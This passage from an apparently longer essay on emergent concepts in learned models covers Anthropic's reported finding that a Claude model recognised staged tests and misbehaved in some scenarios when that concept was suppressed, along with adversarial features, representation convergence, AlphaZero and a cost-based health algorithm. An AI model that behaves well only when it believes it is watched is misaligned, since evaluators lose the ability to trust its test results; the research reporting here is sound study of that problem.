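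Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) reports a search for such a concept inside a model. Anthropic fitted a sparse autoencoder to one checkpoint from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. It then compared the activity of the features at an early checkpoint with their activity in the final model. In staged tests that tempted the model to misbehave, activity grew most in a feature that responded to fake or suspicious content. It also grew considerably in features for fiction, machine-generated text and discussions of AI safety. On ordinary documents, the features' activity hardly changed.

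Anthropic thinks that Sonnet 4.5 could probably recognise tests near the start of post-training, and that this recognition then became more prominent. The UK's AI Security Institute had found that the model was not unusually good at identifying tests when asked to.

To find out whether the concept affected behaviour, Anthropic inhibited it by pushing the model's activity away from a direction associated with tests or fiction at every token. This is stronger than ablation because it can push the activity past zero. Ten of the directions came from the autoencoder, and four came from pairs of prompts, such as one that described a scenario as fictional and one that described it as real.

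Without intervention, the model's output described the situation as a test in over 80 of 100 staged scenarios, and the model misbehaved in none. Inhibiting any of the directions made its output mention tests less often. Inhibiting some of them also led to misbehaviour, usually in 5 or fewer scenarios out of 100 and at most in 8 or 9. Inhibiting ten random features by the same amount produced no misbehaviour, so general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11 per cent of these scenarios without intervention.

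This is reasonably good evidence that recognising tests accounts for some of the model's good behaviour in them, though probably not most of it. Inhibition produced no misbehaviour in a set of scenarios about financial crime, and only one or a few cases in a set of 50 about sabotaging research. Anthropic also could not rule out that some of the directions mixed recognition of tests with something closer to ethical restraint. In an unaltered earlier checkpoint, the features' activity only weakly predicted misbehaviour.

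Training may produce the concept even when it doesn't reward a model for recognising traps. The staged scenarios closely resembled some that Anthropic had used in training, which fits the explanation that such a reward selected the concept. But for its next large model, Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic removed the parts of training that it suspected of encouraging test recognition, and never trained the model on staged temptations. An early checkpoint mentioned tests less often than Sonnet 4.5, but by the end of training the model mentioned them about as often as Sonnet 4.5 did. Anthropic suspects that other training caused this by teaching the model to consider why a user might send a particular request.

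Inhibiting the concept had a weaker effect on Opus 4.5, and in some tests random features had effects of a similar size. In the system card for the later Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model mentions tests much more than its predecessors did and that its internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use. So far, this has had only modest effects on the model's behaviour.

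If Anthropic's suspicion is right, the concept may be hard to remove without also removing something useful. A model that considers why someone is asking can notice a scam, and the same habit will lead it to notice a staged email. Making tests more realistic avoids this problem because it leaves the concept in place but gives the model less reason to apply it.

### Patterns that people cannot see

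Even when the objective is exactly what people want, such as naming the object in a photograph, a concept that serves it in training may fail elsewhere. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues investigated this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). Adversarial examples are pictures that someone has changed too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a network misclassify them.

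Suppose there are two classes, with the label y equal to 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Ilyas and colleagues call a feature f useful if it agrees with the label on average:

E[y · f(x)] > 0

They call it robustly useful if this remains true after the worst small change δ that an opponent could make to each picture:

E[min_δ y · f(x + δ)] > 0

A feature that meets the first condition but not the second is useful and non-robust. Suppose that each of 10,000 pixels is on average 0.02 units brighter than normal in pictures of cats and 0.02 units darker in pictures of dogs, and that each pixel also varies randomly by about 1 unit. A single pixel is almost useless for telling the animals apart. But if the pixels vary independently, their average varies by only about 0.01 units, so whether it is above or below normal identifies the animal in roughly 98 per cent of pictures. An opponent could reverse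 this pattern by shifting every pixel by 0.04 units, and people would see neither the pattern nor the shift.

To test whether real photographs contain such patterns, the researchers chose a new label at random for each photograph in a collection. They then altered the photograph imperceptibly until a trained network gave it that label. For example, they might alter a photograph of a dog until the network classified it as a cat, then label it "cat". Nearly all the new labels would look wrong to a person. Yet a new network trained on these photographs and labels correctly classified 63 per cent of ordinary, unaltered photographs. Guessing among the ten classes would have given 10 per cent, and normal training gave 95.

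In a stricter version, the images in each class received the label of the next class on a list. A network that relied on the visible shapes would learn to give the wrong answer every time. The new network still labelled 44 per cent of ordinary photographs correctly, so it must have learned something other than the shapes. Gabriel Goh later found that some visible features had leaked into the labels in the random version but not in the stricter one, which makes the stricter version's lower figure the better evidence.

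Later work also limited the conclusion in other ways. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that contained no useful patterns of this kind, so the explanation cannot cover every case. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* proposes a different cause, interference between features that share dimensions. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested the non-robust patterns in other kinds of training, such as filling in hidden parts of a picture. The patterns lost most of their usefulness, while robust features remained useful.

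A good objection to a non-robust pattern is that its usefulness depends on conditions that can easily change, such as the absence of an opponent, and apparently also on the kind of training. The tarmac feature has the same weakness, even though people can see tarmac. Being invisible to people is not a good objection to a pattern, because bees find nectar by ultraviolet markings that are real even though we can't see them.

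### Agreement between models

If a concept is an accident of one network or one dataset, other networks may not form it. Agreement between different networks might therefore indicate that their concepts follow real divisions in the world. "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" (Huh et al., 2024) similarly holds that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one learns from pictures and another from text.

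Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that common measures of similarity between models' representations tend to be higher for larger models, even when the representations are unrelated. One such measure, centred kernel alignment, measures how far two models represent the same pairs of inputs as similar. If the activity of two models on 1,000 inputs were pure noise, the standard version of this measure would give them a similarity of about 0.09 with 100 dimensions each, and about 0.5 with 1,000 each, on a scale from 0 to 1.

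The number of layers causes a second problem. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest similarity score. Two models with 12 layers each give 144 comparisons, and two with 48 layers each give 2,304. By chance alone, the highest of 2,304 scores will usually be higher than the highest of 144.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both problems by shuffling. If one model has processed photographs and the other their captions, they reassign the captions to the wrong photographs at random and measure the similarity again. They repeat this many times to find a threshold τ that chance alone rarely exceeds. A similarity s then becomes

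max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ))

For example, if s is 0.55 and τ is 0.5, the corrected similarity is 0.1. When researchers report the highest similarity over all pairs of layers, they also use the highest similarity in the shuffled comparisons.

After this correction, most of the apparent growth in global similarity disappeared, but agreement about neighbours remained. Researchers measure this agreement by taking an item's *k* nearest neighbours in each model and counting how many appear in both lists. With *n* items, the share expected by chance is k/(n − 1), whatever the size of the model. For ten neighbours and 1,001 items, that is 1 per cent. The distances to the neighbours did not match across models. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks converge on which items are near each other.

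Later papers question how to read this result. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the surviving measures capture relations between items, not distances. Weak global similarity might therefore reflect disagreement about distances, so the paper measures relations and distances separately at local and global scales. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that the loss of global convergence can come from applying the correction to the highest similarity over all layers, and concludes that global convergence remains an open question. Agreement about neighbours is thus the better-supported finding, though the correction does not disprove the stronger hypothesis.

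Even strong agreement between networks would not show that their shared concepts were correct, because agreement is good evidence only to the extent that the networks could have gone wrong independently. Gröger and colleagues mention earlier work that attributes convergence to shared training data and objectives as well as to scale. If two networks each misclassify 10 per cent of cases independently, they will both misclassify the same case 1 per cent of the time. If all their errors come from the same flaw in the same data, that figure rises to 10 per cent.

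The health algorithm is a practical example. Obermeyer and colleagues note that the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms of this type by how accurately they predicted cost. Ten algorithms that all predict cost well would largely agree on which patients are high-risk because they share that target. All ten could still underestimate the needs of the same patients.

Two models that agree about neighbours can also disagree about where one concept ends and another begins. Both could place the whale next to the dolphin and the shark next to the tuna, yet one might use a single concept for all four, like the old concept of fish, while the other separates the mammals. Agreement doesn't make a concept intelligible to people either. Pierucci and colleagues point out that two models could converge on a distinction that nobody can describe adequately.

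### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

A concept that differs from human ones may still be good. The program AlphaZero became stronger than any human chess player by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find concepts in AlphaZero that people did not have, and then to teach them to grandmasters.

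They started from positions in which AlphaZero's search preferred one line of play to another. In the network's internal activity, they looked for a direction v that separated the two lines at each step:

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

where z⁺ is the activity for a position in the preferred line and z⁻ the activity for a position in the rejected one. A direction found in this way may be an accident, so they used two filters. They trained an earlier, weaker checkpoint of AlphaZero on example positions, and kept the direction only if this helped the checkpoint to choose better moves in other positions involving the same concept. They also checked whether patterns in AlphaZero's own games accounted for the direction better than patterns in human games did.

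Four leading grandmasters then tried to find the best move in positions that illustrated these concepts. They studied AlphaZero's moves in those positions before trying new positions, where all four chose AlphaZero's move more often than they had at first.

The study had only four participants and no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or from luck in the choice of positions. It also counted AlphaZero's moves as correct, a reasonable assumption given how well AlphaZero plays. The results are modest evidence that people can learn some of a machine's unfamiliar concepts, and a good reason not to reject a concept merely because experts don't already use it.

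Chess avoids some of the difficulties in the other cases. The rules define winning, so a program that learns to win is not optimizing a proxy for something else. The rules also stay the same, and anyone who doubts a concept can test it in a game. The health algorithm lacked these advantages, because the data contained no direct record of need and nobody could see how a patient would have fared with a different score.

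### Who is answerable for a concept nobody chose

When an emergent concept causes harm, it can be unclear whom to hold responsible. In 2004, Andreas Matthias called this a responsibility gap. The makers of a learning machine cannot fully predict what it will do, so blaming them may seem unfair, but there may be nobody else to blame.

To assign blame, we need to know what went wrong, which depends on what counts as using the concept correctly. Some philosophers think the history that produced a concept sets this standard, as in the example of the frog that detects flies. Training kept the health algorithm's way of scoring patients because the scores matched their costs, so on this view "high-risk" means something like "likely to be expensive". If so, the algorithm applied its concept correctly, and the mistake was to treat its scores as a measure of need.

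An advantage of this view is that the standard does not depend on what anyone says about the concept. However, Pesonen (2026), in *Rethinking mental representation through the epistemology of modeling*, points out that after decades of work it is still hard to determine from such theories what a state represents, even in simple cases. The health algorithm's history fits both "likely to be expensive" and "ill and able to get treatment", if the two went together in the training data. A concept's history also explains why the concept exists but does not give anyone a reason to keep using it.

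Pesonen thinks that almost anything can represent anything else if it is adequate for some purpose of its user. He is writing about human minds and scientific models, and he notes that a model can be literally false and still very useful. Extended to the health algorithm, his view implies that the same score can be adequate for an insurer estimating next year's spending but inadequate for a hospital looking for its sickest patients. On this view, the people who adopted a cost prediction to find those patients made the mistake.

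But the patients are not users of the score. If the hospital had wanted only to identify expensive patients, the concept would have been adequate for its purpose, and a sick patient who missed out would have had no grounds for complaint under this standard. This is no objection to Pesonen's theory, which is about representation rather than ethics, but it does show that adequacy for the user is not enough to justify a concept.

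Matthieu Queloz argues that criticism of a concept should consider its moral, social and political effects as well as how well it helps people acquire knowledge. On this view, harm to patients would count against a concept. One might object that this is the wrong kind of reason. Harming someone does not make a belief false, nor does it show that a concept describes anything wrongly.

Queloz considers this worry misplaced, and the health case supports him. Whether a patient will cost $35,000 next year is a question of fact that moral arguments can't settle. But the harm done by using that figure to decide which patients to offer nurses is an ordinary reason not to use it that way. Moral criticism of the concept can therefore leave all the factual predictions unchanged.

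A concept may also affect people once it spreads beyond the system that formed it. Lena Wang (2026), in a philosophy talk, argued that predictive models construct social concepts that can replace our own and so change how people think of themselves. If doctors relied on the risk score for long enough, they might come to think of a "complex patient" as someone with many hospital bills, and a patient with few bills might come to see herself as fairly healthy. This danger is plausible, but showing that it had happened would require evidence of how doctors and patients used the concept before and after the score was introduced.

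Matthias's responsibility gap is small in the health case. Nobody specified which combinations of claims should count as high-risk, but people chose cost as the target, set the threshold and decided to use the score. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* suggests that several groups might have lacked the knowledge to catch the problem. Data scientists may not have realised how much unequal access to care would affect a prediction of cost, ethics and compliance staff may not have known how to check for differences between groups, and doctors may not have known that a low score could reflect a lack of treatment. This ignorance can reduce an individual doctor's blame, but it is a weaker excuse for organisations that could have trained their staff or commissioned a check.

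The concept of being tested is a harder case, because Anthropic did not choose it and partly failed to prevent it. Anthropic can still be responsible for looking for such concepts, publishing what it finds and allowing for them when it interprets its tests. It would be less responsible if no available method could have revealed a concept, but it would bear some responsibility even then, because developers know that present methods miss things and still decide how much to entrust to the model.

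### Five checks on the health algorithm's concept

One can combine these arguments into five checks, made in order: whether the system uses the concept, what it uses the concept for, whether the concept holds on new data, whether there is a better concept that needs similar resources, and who bears the consequences of the concept's errors. None of the works above proposes this sequence.

The health system's own rule is enough to show that it used the concept. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically, so a small difference in score could decide whether a patient did. Showing that a network uses a concept inside it would instead require an intervention such as ablation.

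The second check reveals the main fault, which is the gap between need and cost. Noticing it requires writing down the purpose separately from the training objective, because anyone who described both as "predicting risk" would have missed the gap.

On new data, the concept predicted cost but not illness. Its relation to illness could also change without warning. If a hospital opened a clinic in a neighbourhood that had none, residents would start to cost more, and their scores would rise even though they were no sicker.

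A better concept was available from much the same data. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new algorithms, one to predict total costs, one to predict avoidable costs and one to predict the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. They trained the algorithms on two-thirds of the data, tested them on the rest, and did not include race as an input. The table compares the patients whom two of these algorithms placed in the top 3 per cent.

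| The algorithm predicts | Share of all costs from its top 3 per cent of patients | Black patients among them |
|---|---|---|
| total cost | 16.5% | 14.1% |
| active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 26.7% |

When the algorithm predicted illness instead of cost, the patients it identified accounted for somewhat less of the spending, but the share who were Black nearly doubled. The researchers then worked with the developer on a version that combined predictions of cost and health. Black patients had been sicker than White patients with the same score, and this version reduced that gap by 84 per cent. A hospital that cared mainly about its budget might still prefer to predict cost, but it could not claim to have no practical alternative.

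The last check is who bears the errors. They fell mainly on sick patients whose care had cost little, and these patients were disproportionately Black. The hospital would have struggled to notice these errors in its own figures. A patient whose low score keeps her out of the programme may continue to receive little treatment and so cost little, and her records would then make the score look correct.
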